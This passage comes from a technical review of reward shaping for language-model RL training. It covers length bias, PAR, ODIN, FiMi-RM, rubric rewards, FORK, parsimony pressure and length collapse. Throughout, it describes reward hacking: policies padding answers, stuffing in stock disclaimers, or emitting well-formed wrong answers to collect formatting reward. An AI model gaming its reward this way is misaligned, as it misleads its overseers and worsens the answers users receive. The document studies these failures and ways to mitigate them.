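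The limits in min–max scaling move too, but the rewards always fit between 0 and 1. If the scores range over 10 points, each point is worth 0.1, which is equivalent to keeping the raw score and making the KL penalty ten times as strong. In another of their tests, raising the KL penalty tenfold also reduced exploitation, though PAR reached a higher win rate at a similar score. Min–max scaling may therefore have worked mostly by strengthening the KL penalty relative to the reward.

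The log-sigmoid has a fixed ceiling of 0 but no floor. It is steeper than PAR's curve at any given distance from each curve's own reference point, and its reference point is higher, so it levels off later. That could explain why it did better than the running clip and worse than PAR.

A fixed clip is simpler than PAR but harder to set. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested a clip that kept scores between −c and c. They trained the older chat model Vicuna-7B with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm without a critic. A well-chosen c improved PPO's results at lengths close to the starting model's, but a tight limit of c = 1 kept ReMax from learning effectively. Reward models don't share a common scale, so a limit that works for one may be useless for another. A hard clip also gives all scores beyond the limit the same reward, whereas PAR still gives a higher score slightly more.

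### A smaller effect under GRPO

GRPO removes much of PAR's benefit, because dividing by the group's standard deviation expands the small differences that the sigmoid leaves. Suppose four answers score 4, 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference. Their PAR rewards differ by at most 0.017. GRPO gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 with the raw scores, and −1.64, +0.05, +0.68 and +0.91 with PAR. The top answer's advantage falls by only about a third, even though one more point at that level adds almost nothing to the PAR reward.

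Mean-and-deviation scaling and min–max scaling have even less effect. They only shift and stretch the scores, and GRPO's own normalization cancels both changes when they are the same for every answer in a group.

Fu and colleagues found that PAR did slightly better than the raw score late in GRPO training. They report no reward hacking under GRPO even with the raw score, because the reward model's score fell when the win rate did. Reward hacking can still occur under GRPO, though. In Li and colleagues' chat experiments, plain GRPO doubled the length of the answers.

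Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, saw the same kind of failure with a much larger and newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They trained it for creative writing on a reward model alone, using a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The reward model's score kept rising, but the score on an outside benchmark peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by the end of training, when almost every story contained the word "galactic".

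Their remedy is nearly the opposite of PAR because it has to identify each exploit, whereas PAR limits the gain from all exploits, including ones nobody has noticed. Every five training steps, a language model examines recent outputs and may add a penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to favor. A second model checks each output for the listed habits, and the reward drops by 0.5 for each one it finds. The final benchmark score rose to 60.5.

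The main evidence for PAR comes from models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 provided every quality measure in the comparison, so any bias in its judgments affects all the results.

### Separating length from quality in the reward model

A designer can also try to remove the preference for length from the reward model itself. *ODIN* does this with two outputs, or *heads*, that share the same network. One head produces a quality score $r^Q$ and the other a length score $r^L$. During reward-model training, the sum of the two has to predict which answer people preferred, as in the usual Bradley–Terry model. A second term in the training loss pushes the heads apart:

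$$\big|\rho(r^Q,L)\big|-\rho(r^L,L)$$

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation, computed over a batch of answers. It measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The loss is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. A third term pushes the weights of the two heads to be orthogonal, so that they rely on different features of the text. The trainer then discards the length head and uses only $r^Q$ to reward the policy.

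Chen and colleagues tested this on conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset:

| | Ordinary reward model | Quality head |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the rankings by score and by length (Kendall's τ) | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy where people preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy where people preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

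The correlation disappeared with almost no loss of overall accuracy. But when people preferred the shorter answer, the quality head still scored the longer one higher more than half the time. A model can therefore favor longer answers within pairs even when the correlation across the dataset is near zero.

They also compared the quality head with a linear length penalty, αL, subtracted from an ordinary reward model's score. The penalty improved the tradeoff between answer quality and length, but less than the quality head did. They suggest that a linear penalty can remove only a linear correlation with length, while the quality head had also lost its rank correlation with length. Eight students who compared answers of similar average length preferred those from the policies trained with the quality head.

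In Fu and colleagues' comparison, however, ODIN did as badly as any method. After one epoch, its win rate was 0.0% and its average length was 3,672, the longest of any method and four times the starting model's. Its best checkpoint scored 69.0%, in line with the other methods. Chen and colleagues had evaluated three checkpoints from each run and kept the best combinations of quality and length, which would hide a late collapse.

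The quality head's score also has no upper limit. Reward-model training removes the score's correlation with length among answers in the preference data, but the policy can produce answers unlike these or exploit a feature other than length. PAR and ODIN address different parts of the problem, and a designer could apply PAR's sigmoid to ODIN's quality score.

### Fitting the shape of the bias

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, wanted to learn how the score depends on length before removing the bias. (They are a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who combined truncation with ordinary fine-tuning.) Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

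1. Train an ordinary reward model, including its length bias.
2. Train a tiny network of about 6,400 parameters to predict the reward model's score from the answer's length alone.
3. Continue training the reward model to predict preferences while minimizing its correlation with the tiny network's prediction. The two models take turns, each training for eight steps at a time, so the prediction can follow any bias that remains.

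The second stage produces a curve of the average score at each length. For a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B and trained on dialogue data, the curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then became much flatter and fell slightly in places.

They then used each reward model to choose the best of eight answers from the same Qwen2.5-7B model. In this table, the win rates are length-controlled and compare the chosen answers with the untrained policy's:

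| Reward model | Win rate | Average length, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3% | 638 |
| Ordinary, with a linear length penalty | 69.2% | 620 |
| ODIN | 71.4% | 512 |
| FiMi-RM, with a straight line instead of the tiny network | 71.7% | 501 |
| FiMi-RM, with a polynomial | 67.1% | 722 |
| FiMi-RM | 72.6% | 543 |

FiMi-RM also helped in GRPO training, raising the length-controlled win rate from 58.8% to 67.4% while the average answer shrank from 1,285 characters to 999.

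If the curve measures the flaw correctly, a penalty that levels off should correct it better than a linear one. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 for each of the first 100 tokens and nothing after that. A linear penalty of 0.01 per token cancels the bonus up to 100 tokens, but it subtracts 3 points from a 300-token answer that gained only 1. A weaker penalty of 0.0033 per token roughly cancels the bonus at 300 tokens but leaves two thirds of it at 100. A penalty of 0.01 per token, capped at 1, cancels the bonus at every length because both stop growing at 100 tokens.

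The straight line came within a percentage point of the full method, with slightly shorter answers. The polynomial did worse than no correction at all, so a more flexible curve isn't always better. Most of the benefit seems to come from making the reward model less sensitive to length in some reasonable way, at least for answers as short as these.

The curve also includes any real advantage of longer answers, because it shows the average score at each length. Zhao and colleagues note that people often want detail and sometimes ask for it, so the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero. Because the tiny network learns only to correlate with the score, its curve shows the shape of the bias but not its size, and a designer would still have to choose the penalty's ceiling.

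The greatest uncertainty is about longer answers. With the ordinary reward model, GRPO produced answers of roughly 300 tokens, about three times the length at which the curve flattens. If extra length had stopped raising the reward at 100 tokens, there would have been little incentive for answers this long. The extra text may have improved the answers, or it may have been padding of kinds that were rare in the preference data but that the reward model still scored highly. A penalty that levels off at 100 tokens would do almost nothing to discourage such padding.

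## Charging for items, steps and program size

A reward can also pay for size without any bias towards long text. This happens with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for one particular prompt, each worth some points. Developers use rubrics for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of the points it earns:

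$$R=\frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $s_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. An extra sentence may meet another criterion and rarely loses points. The policy therefore gains by writing more, even if the judge applies every criterion correctly.

### What rubrics pay for

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sorted 12,956 rubric criteria from 500 prompts by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%.

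When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts, its average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778 with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of two judge models. Three frontier models also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for including something, share met | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Criteria for avoiding something, share met | 51.6% | 49.6% |
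| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The share of safety-disclaimer criteria met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest increase for any type of criterion, and a stock sentence is enough to meet them.

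Answers grew more with a weaker judge, becoming 4.1 times as long with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 2.8 times with GPT-OSS-120B. The weaker judge often gave credit for a related idea or for half of a two-part requirement. By the end of training, all three reference models rejected 65% of the criteria it had newly credited. If a passing mention gets the same points as an explanation, adding topics increases the reward even more.

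The lower factual score may reflect a larger number of claims more than less reliable ones. The judges were told to base factual correctness on the number of false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer. As answers to the same prompt met more of the inclusion criteria, they made more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false ones (0.20), but the share of false claims didn't change (−0.01). Mahmoud and colleagues also describe the link between rubric structure and length as a correlation, because they didn't train on a rubric with different weights.

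### Shorter answers with the same fault

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether shortening the answers is enough to restore their quality, using Qwen3-4B and medical rubrics from the same collection. It measures both coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* is the score on the detailed rubrics of HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of medical conversations. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were kept out of training. It depends on whether the answer gets the main decision right for the patient, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

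Training on the weighted sum made answers four times as long. One of them first told the user to call 911 after 2,165 characters.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
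| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Halving the response limit cut length by 42% but barely changed appropriateness. The test is limited because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the original model's. A lower cap also doesn't change the reward for each item added below the cap. The results for ProRubric, the paper's own method, are better evidence that length alone wasn't responsible. Its answers averaged about 9,800 characters, probably longer than those of the length-limited policy, yet they scored almost ten points higher on appropriateness.

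ProRubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points. If the criteria hold independently with probabilities $p_j$, raising the probability of criterion $i$ in group $k$ increases the expected reward at the rate

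$$\frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j\ne i}p_j$$

where $W_k$ is the group's total weight and the product covers the group's other criteria. Take a group of four equally weighted criteria. If the policy meets each of the other three half the time, improving the fourth earns half as much as it would under a weighted sum. At 90%, it earns 2.9 times as much. The policy gains little from an easy item in a group it usually fails, and a lot from completing a group that it nearly satisfies.

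Edits to the original model's answers show the difference before any training. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. When the same criteria were scored in all-or-nothing groups, naming the extra item lowered the reward by 0.3.

Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and no version trained on these rewards came near the untrained model's score of 54.1. Points from different groups still add up, so extra material can still raise the reward. Putting every criterion into one group removes that incentive, but then all rollouts received the same reward in about two thirds of GRPO's rollout groups, which left the policy nothing to learn from in those groups. The effect of the weighted sum also varied by task,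 with appropriateness falling by 28.9 points in medicine and 7.1 in dialogue but rising by 16.0 in writing.

### Making each sentence count

A rubric score resembles what information retrieval calls *recall*, the share of the wanted material that the answer includes. Its counterpart is *precision*, the share of the included material that was wanted. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, combine the two in a reward called FORK, which they compute as follows:

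1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence and drops greetings and headings.
2. For each criterion, the model marks the sentences that help to meet it and divides one point of credit equally among them. If four sentences repeat the same advice, each gets a quarter of a point.
3. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold, which the model chooses for that answer.
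4. The model separately checks whether each sentence is factually correct.

Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. The reward is the weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\beta^2\,\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally, and a larger β gives more weight to recall. A harmonic mean stays low if either quantity is low, so a policy can't make up for a page of filler by covering a few more criteria.

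Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical rubrics. GPT-5.4 compared each policy's answers with the original model's.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Recall only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Recall with two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| A judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
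| FORK with a simpler check for necessity | 33.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% | 4,312 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

(The abstract puts the starting win rate at 10.6%, but that figure belongs to OnlineRubrics, a method that adds criteria during training.)

The two criteria added in the third row required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They barely helped, probably because each is one more item in a weighted sum, so breaking it subtracts a fixed number of points. An answer with one needless sentence has already lost those points, and the next fifty needless sentences bring no further penalty, whereas FORK's precision falls with each one.

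FORK also worked on science questions, where training on recall alone had done less damage. With β = 1.25, answers averaged 3,038 characters and won 61.5% of comparisons with the original model. With recall alone, answers averaged 4,453 characters and won 38.6%.

The hardest part is deciding which sentences are necessary. The training judge's decisions on this correlated at only 0.53 with the majority view of three frontier models, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness. FORK's method of dividing credit did better than asking the judge directly. In a test on 40 answers, Ryu and colleagues removed about 40% of the sentences, starting with those the method had marked unnecessary, with almost no loss of recall. The win rates come from the instructions Mahmoud and colleagues used, which favor concise answers, but FORK also won 84.8% of comparisons under different instructions.

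### A precision term or a length charge

Against pure filler, a precision term behaves like a length penalty. Suppose an answer has n sentences, U of them are necessary and correct, and its recall is R. Precision is then U/n, and with β = 1 the reward becomes

$$F_1=\frac{2R}{1+nR/U}$$

If U and R stay fixed, the reward again falls hyperbolically as the number of sentences grows. With R = 0.5 and U = 10, it is 0.67 for 10 sentences, 0.50 for 20 and 0.33 for 40. Each extra filler sentence lowers the reward by less than the one before, but that doesn't cause runaway growth in length here, because sentences that meet no criterion add nothing to recall.

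With a precision term, a sentence's effect on the reward depends on whether it is useful. Starting from 20 sentences, adding a useless one lowers the reward from 0.500 to 0.488, while adding a necessary and correct one that raises recall to 0.52 lifts the reward to 0.522. A length charge deducts the same amount for both sentences but can still favor the useful one. At a charge of 0.01 per sentence, the useful sentence adds 0.02 in recall for a net gain of 0.01, and the useless one loses 0.01. A well-chosen charge can therefore remove filler from a rubric-trained policy, but the designer has to find the rate, and the charge can't penalize a false sentence for being false.

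*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that recent evaluations on HealthBench penalize longer answers. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's benchmark of real chats with clinicians, doesn't penalize answers up to a set length, which leaves room for a proper clinical explanation. Beyond that, a model's score falls linearly with length, and the penalty doesn't level off.

The results above suggest roughly what rate such a charge needs. In Ryu and colleagues' experiment, training on recall alone raised recall by 13.1 points and added 6,763 characters, a gain of 1.9 points per 1,000 characters. FORK raised recall by 9.9 points and added 1,101 characters, or 9.0 points per 1,000. If the allowance equaled the original model's average length, any charge between those two rates would score the recall-only policy below the original model and the FORK policy above it, which matches the win rates.

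The right range for a length penalty varies between experiments. Mahmoud and colleagues' policy gained 13.5 points for 3,692 extra characters, or 3.7 points per 1,000 characters. A penalty of 3 points per 1,000 would still rank that policy above its original model, although the judges without a rubric preferred the original. None of these experiments trained a policy on a rubric score minus a graded length penalty, so they don't show whether a well-set penalty could match FORK.

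### Counting labels

A reward with a precision term can still encourage excessive output if it doesn't count repetition. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list the emotions a person shows in a video, with no fixed set of labels. Their reward first merges synonyms and related emotions, so that "joyful" can match "happy". It then compares the predicted labels with human ones and combines precision and recall.

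Merging also removes duplicates, so a prediction of "happy, joyful, cheerful" may count as one emotion, and the two extra words then don't lower precision. If the model isn't sure which words will match, it gains by adding more, and the trained model produced long, redundant lists. FORK avoids this by counting every sentence in the denominator, including repeated ones, and by splitting credit among them.

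Lian and colleagues multiplied the reward by a factor based on the raw number of labels. If the model predicts n labels and the human annotation has m, the factor is 1 as long as n ≤ m. Beyond that they tried three versions:

| Penalty factor | Formula | m = 3, n = 4 | m = 3, n = 6 | m = 3, n = 12 | Score, one run | Score, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | $1/(n-m+1)$ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 67.60 | 67.74 ± 0.15 |
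| Medium | $m/n$ | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 67.79 | 68.05 ± 0.33 |
| Loose | $\log m/\log n$ | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 68.05 | 68.00 ± 0.10 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 68.39 | – |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists and lowered accuracy by less than a point. Looser penalties seemed to do better in single runs, but the medium and loose versions performed equally well over three runs. Lian and colleagues advise against the strict version because the reward deteriorated during training.

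They don't explain the deterioration, but the strict factor's formula may be the cause. The factor depends on the absolute excess, so one label too many halves the reward whether the annotation has three labels or ten. With ten, the medium factor takes away only 9% for the same mistake. The policy has no access to the number of labels the annotators chose, so its safest response under the strict factor is to list very few.

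When annotations are short, the loose factor can also penalize extra labels more than the medium or strict one. If the annotation has a single label, log m is zero, so the loose factor reduces the reward to zero as soon as the model predicts two labels. The strict and medium factors would halve it. With two human labels and three predicted ones, the loose factor is 0.63 and the medium one 0.67. A designer could avoid the zero by using log(m + 1)/log(n + 1), which is 0.63 for one human label and two predicted ones.

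### Bloat in genetic programming

Genetic programming searches for a program by imitating evolution, and researchers in that field were penalizing program size long before language models existed. The search starts with a population of random programs, usually stored as trees in which each node is an operation, a variable or a constant. It runs every program on test cases, gives each one a fitness score, and picks parents, favoring high scorers. *Crossover* then creates new programs by replacing a branch of one parent with a branch of another.

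After some generations, the trees often keep growing while fitness barely improves, which is called *bloat*. This can happen even when the fitness score doesn't favor size. Much of the added code has no effect, like an expression that adds x − x, but it can protect a program's descendants. If a swap replaces a branch that had no effect, the resulting program may still work as before.

The standard remedy, *parsimony pressure*, subtracts a penalty c for each node, so a program with fitness f and ℓ nodes gets an adjusted fitness of f − cℓ. A fixed c has the same drawback as a fixed penalty per token, because the right value depends on the problem and changes during the search.

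Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Parsimony Pressure Made Easy*, derive a value of c for each generation. Suppose the search picks parents with probability proportional to fitness, and that crossover on average leaves size unchanged, since the nodes removed from one tree go to another. The expected change in average size is then

$$E[\Delta\bar\ell]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\ell,f)}{\bar f}$$

where $\bar f$ is the average fitness. Programs grow when larger ones tend to be fitter. Replacing f with f − cℓ turns the covariance into Cov(ℓ, f) − c Var(ℓ), which is zero when

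$$c=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\ell,f)}{\operatorname{Var}(\ell)}$$

The penalty per node, c, is the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from size. For example, four programs with 10, 20, 30 and 40 nodes might have fitness 4, 5, 7 and 8. The covariance of size and fitness is 17.5 and the average fitness is 6, so without a penalty the average size would rise by 17.5/6, or about 2.9 nodes, in the next generation. The variance of size is 125, so c = 17.5/125 = 0.14. Subtracting 0.14 per node gives adjusted scores of 2.6, 2.2, 2.8 and 2.4, and the expected average size stays at 25.

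In this example, a guessed value of c can easily be too small or too large. At 0.05, the programs still grow by 2.4 nodes. At 0.2, the average size falls by 7.5 nodes in one generation, and the fittest program has an adjusted score of zero and no chance of becoming a parent.

With the calculated value, the program with the highest fitness drops to third place even if it needs its 40 nodes, because covariance can't distinguish useful size from bloat. The fitted curve in FiMi-RM similarly can't distinguish useful length from bias. Holding the average size constant also slows the search when a problem needs larger programs than the population contains, so Poli and McPhee's method lets the designer choose a target average size that changes over time.

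The alternative is to limit the depth of the tree or its number of nodes. One common rule discards an offspring that exceeds the limit and keeps a copy of its parent instead. Dignum and Poli (2008), in *Crossover, Sampling, Bloat and the Harmful Effects of Size Limits*, found that a limit can speed up bloat in the early generations. Repeated crossover produces many very small programs. Most are too simple to score well, so selection favors the larger ones and the average size rises. A size limit further increases the share of small programs, which strengthens this effect. The limit still guarantees a maximum size, but it doesn't prevent growth below that maximum.

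This mechanism is specific to crossover and doesn't apply to a language model trained with GRPO. The covariance formula transfers more easily. For a group of rollouts, the same slope would be the per-token penalty that removes the linear relation between reward and length. A trainer would have to recompute this penalty for each group, and the penalty would also cancel any real advantage of longer answers.

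### Tool calls, turns and lines of code

An agent that searches the web or runs programs can also waste tool calls and turns. A penalty per call is easier to interpret than a penalty per token, because each call has a price and takes time. If success is worth 1 and each call subtracts 0.05 from the reward, another call increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points.

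As with token penalties, GRPO can amplify even a tiny penalty per call when every rollout in a group succeeds. Training then discourages an extra call even if it was a sensible check that happened to find nothing. Because call counts are small whole numbers, the rollouts in many groups will all make the same number of calls, and the penalty will have no effect.

The unit being penalized determines how the agent can avoid the penalty. A penalty on the number of turns encourages it to pack more into each turn, while a penalty on the length of each turn, like the cosine one described earlier, doesn't limit the number of turns.

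For code, a per-line penalty rewards cramming several statements into one line. Counting the nodes of the program's syntax tree, as genetic programming does, avoids this because reformatting doesn't change the tree. But a node count doesn't distinguish a redundant branch from an error check that the tests never trigger. If, apart from the penalty, the reward depends only on passing those tests, deleting either one raises the reward.

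## How length penalties fail in training

A length penalty on reasoning can fail in the same way as a penalty on program size, by giving a shorter, worse answer a higher reward than a longer, better one. A smaller penalty coefficient corrects this. In other failed runs, the average reward drops along with the quality, so the cause lies in how the algorithm turns rewards into updates, and a smaller coefficient may not help.

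### Length collapse that raises the reward

*Length collapse* is a training failure in which outputs shrink until the policy can no longer solve problems it used to solve. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a rapid collapse in *Selective Latent Thinking*. They used GRPO to further train a Llama-3.2-1B model that had already learned to write short worked solutions to grade-school problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.005 per token in both cases.

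| | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | MultiArith | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.9%, 78 tokens | 15.3%, 97 tokens | 97.8%, 41 tokens | 64.3%, 40 tokens |
| After 30 steps | 41.6%, 48 tokens | 12.2%, 60 tokens | 92.2%, 28 tokens | 60.7%, 26 tokens |
| After 50 steps | 35.6%, 29 tokens | 8.1%, 40 tokens | 83.9%, 18 tokens | 54.3%, 17 tokens |

On GSM8K, the shorter answers earned a higher average reward. It rose from 0.147 at the start (0.539 for correctness minus 0.392 for length) to 0.209 after 50 steps (0.356 minus 0.147). Accuracy fell by 18 points while answers became 49 tokens shorter, a change that raises the average reward whenever the penalty exceeds 0.0037 per token. A version of the same model that answers without any reasoning scores 21.2%, which would earn about 0.21, so the policy had little incentive to keep its remaining 29 tokens. The same penalty was also too high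 for MultiArith, where the average reward fell from 0.77 to 0.75.

Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that a length penalty on written reasoning isn't enough, but they tried only one coefficient and applied it to wrong answers too. Their own method lets the model replace predictable stretches of text with single internal vectors. When training with it, they doubled the penalty to 0.01 per written token but applied it only to correct answers. GSM8K accuracy rose from 43.7% to 46.5% while the written reasoning stayed at about 31 tokens. This isn't a direct comparison, because that model could move text into vectors instead of dropping it, but it does show that a large per-token penalty doesn't always lead to collapse.

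### Length collapse that lowers the reward

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, set out to isolate the effect of a length term on wrong answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on about 15,000 math problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. Apart from a fixed bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

$$r=c+0.3\,c\left(1-\frac{L}{L_{\max}}\right)-\beta\,(1-c)\left(1-\frac{L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

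where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $L_{\max}$ is 8,192 tokens. A correct answer gets a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity, and β sets the size of the length term on wrong answers. The original model scored 88.8% on MATH500 with 5,553 tokens.

| Steps | β = 0, one seed | β = 0, another seed | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2%, 5,142 | 87.8%, 4,753 | 89.2%, 4,666 | 88.0%, 4,793 | 88.2%, 5,111 |
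| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 86.8%, 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0%, 3,937 | 80.6%, 1,634 | 76.0%, 1,598 | 83.8%, 1,823 | 87.6%, 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 62.8%, 832 | 82.8%, 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 | 61.8%, 991 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

All three runs with a non-zero β collapsed, as did one of the two runs with β = 0. Lee and colleagues conclude that a length term on wrong answers reliably causes collapse, even at β = 0.01, and that restricting the term to correct answers is necessary but not sufficient for stability.

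The sweep is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If every run had an even chance of collapsing regardless of β, all three would still collapse one time in eight. As printed, the formula's last term penalizes short wrong answers the most and doesn't penalize a wrong answer that fills all 8,192 tokens, so it should make wrong answers longer. But Lee and colleagues' explanation assumes a penalty that grows with length. The measured lengths don't show which is right. Among the three runs with a non-zero β, outputs at steps 200, 400 and 600 were longer when β was larger, as the printed formula would suggest, but one of the runs with β = 0 had the longest outputs of all five. If Lee and colleagues did train with the printed formula, a likelier cause of the collapses is the brevity bonus on correct answers, which all five runs shared.

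Their wider comparison has the same problem. They count collapses in all eight rewards with a continuous length term on wrong answers, and in one of the other six. One of the eight penalized every answer by length, subtracting $0.3L/L_{\max}$, and ended at 68.0% with 561 tokens. But the eight also seem to include GRPO-LEAD, a reward from other researchers whose printed formula gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length. It ended at 55.8% with 1,005 tokens.

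Unlike the collapse in the Llama run, these collapses didn't increase the reward, because the bonus of at most 0.3 for short answers couldn't make up for the lost accuracy. When β is 0, a correct answer gets a reward between 1 and 1.3, and a wrong one gets 0. On MATH500, the original model would therefore average at least 0.888, while the collapsed model, which got 59.6% of answers right, would average at most 0.775.

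As in the earlier examples, GRPO's division by the standard deviation keeps advantages from shrinking along with the differences in length. A policy that solves a problem 95% of the time produces a group of 16 correct answers 44% of the time, and in those groups the brevity bonus acts at full strength however little text remains to cut. Lee and colleagues also blame this division, but they argue that advantages grow without limit as the lengths in a group converge. That can't be right as stated, because in a group of two answers of unequal length the advantages are always +1 and −1, and in a group of 16 no advantage can exceed √15, or about 3.9.

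Regardless of this experiment, there is still a good case for penalizing length only in correct answers, because doing so keeps all-wrong groups from training the policy to fail in fewer tokens. This doesn't help with groups in which every answer is right.

Even the β = 0 run that survived on MATH500 did serious damage elsewhere. Its score on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems, fell from 55.3% to 33.2%. Lee and colleagues designed a remedy called ACOER, which limits the brevity bonus to correct answers and adds two controls:

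- It measures length against a budget, set at 85% of the running average length of correct answers and never below 512 tokens.
- It starts the coefficient at 0.02 and raises it in steps of 2% while accuracy holds. When accuracy has fallen by two points or more over 100 steps, it cuts the coefficient by 5%.

With ACOER, the model reached 88.4% on MATH500 with 2,134 tokens and stayed at 55.3% on OlympiadBench with 46% fewer tokens. On the hardest of MATH500's five levels, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. Overall, ACOER was a clear improvement over the plain bonus, but the evidence is a single run of one small model, and one in two runs with the plain bonus also avoided outright collapse.

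The controls also have gaps. When every answer in a group is correct, GRPO cancels the coefficient, so lowering it protects only groups that mix correct and incorrect answers. As outputs get shorter, the budget shrinks, and each token saved adds more to the bonus because it is a larger share of the budget. The bonus is $\log(1+5(1-L/B))/\log 6$, where $L$ is the answer's length and $B$ is the budget. The logarithm's argument reaches zero at $L = 1.2B$, only 2% above the running average length, so the code must cap the formula before that point to handle longer answers.

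In the runs that collapsed, the share of groups with identical rewards passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell. It stayed below 35% in the stable runs.

### Penalties on a policy that can't yet solve the task

At the opposite extreme, a policy that solves a problem 1% of the time produces only wrong answers in 85% of its groups of 16. If the length penalty applies to every answer, the advantages in those groups depend only on length, so the policy learns to write shorter answers long before it learns the task.

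Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) came across such failures by accident in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*. They had a language model write 50 reward functions over five rounds, and after each round they showed it how the earlier functions had ranked. They tested each function by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K for 500 steps with that function and three fixed rewards for correct formatting and correct answers. They scored each trained model by F1, which combines the share of its readable answers that are right with a measure that falls when outputs contain no readable answer.

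The fixed rewards alone gave an F1 of 0.609. With three of the new functions, F1 fell to 0.059 (`efficiency_vs_accuracy`), 0.105 (`thinking_no_answer_leak`) and 0.172 (`thinking_length_range`). Judging by their names, two of these functions concerned length or efficiency. Ahmadi and colleagues attribute all three failures to harsh penalties with no correctness gate, which dominated training before the policy had found any behavior that earned a high reward. This explanation is plausible, but the main results compare different functions rather than the same function with and without a gate.

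In a control run that combined the fixed rewards with five randomly drawn functions, including `efficiency_vs_accuracy`, accuracy fell to 2.4%. Based on the reported scores, about 32 of the 1,319 answers were right and only about 10 outputs lacked a readable answer, so the policy had learned to write a well-formed wrong answer to nearly every question. It could still score fairly well this way, because the fixed rewards give up to 5 points for formatting and only 4.5 more points for a right answer than for a wrong one.

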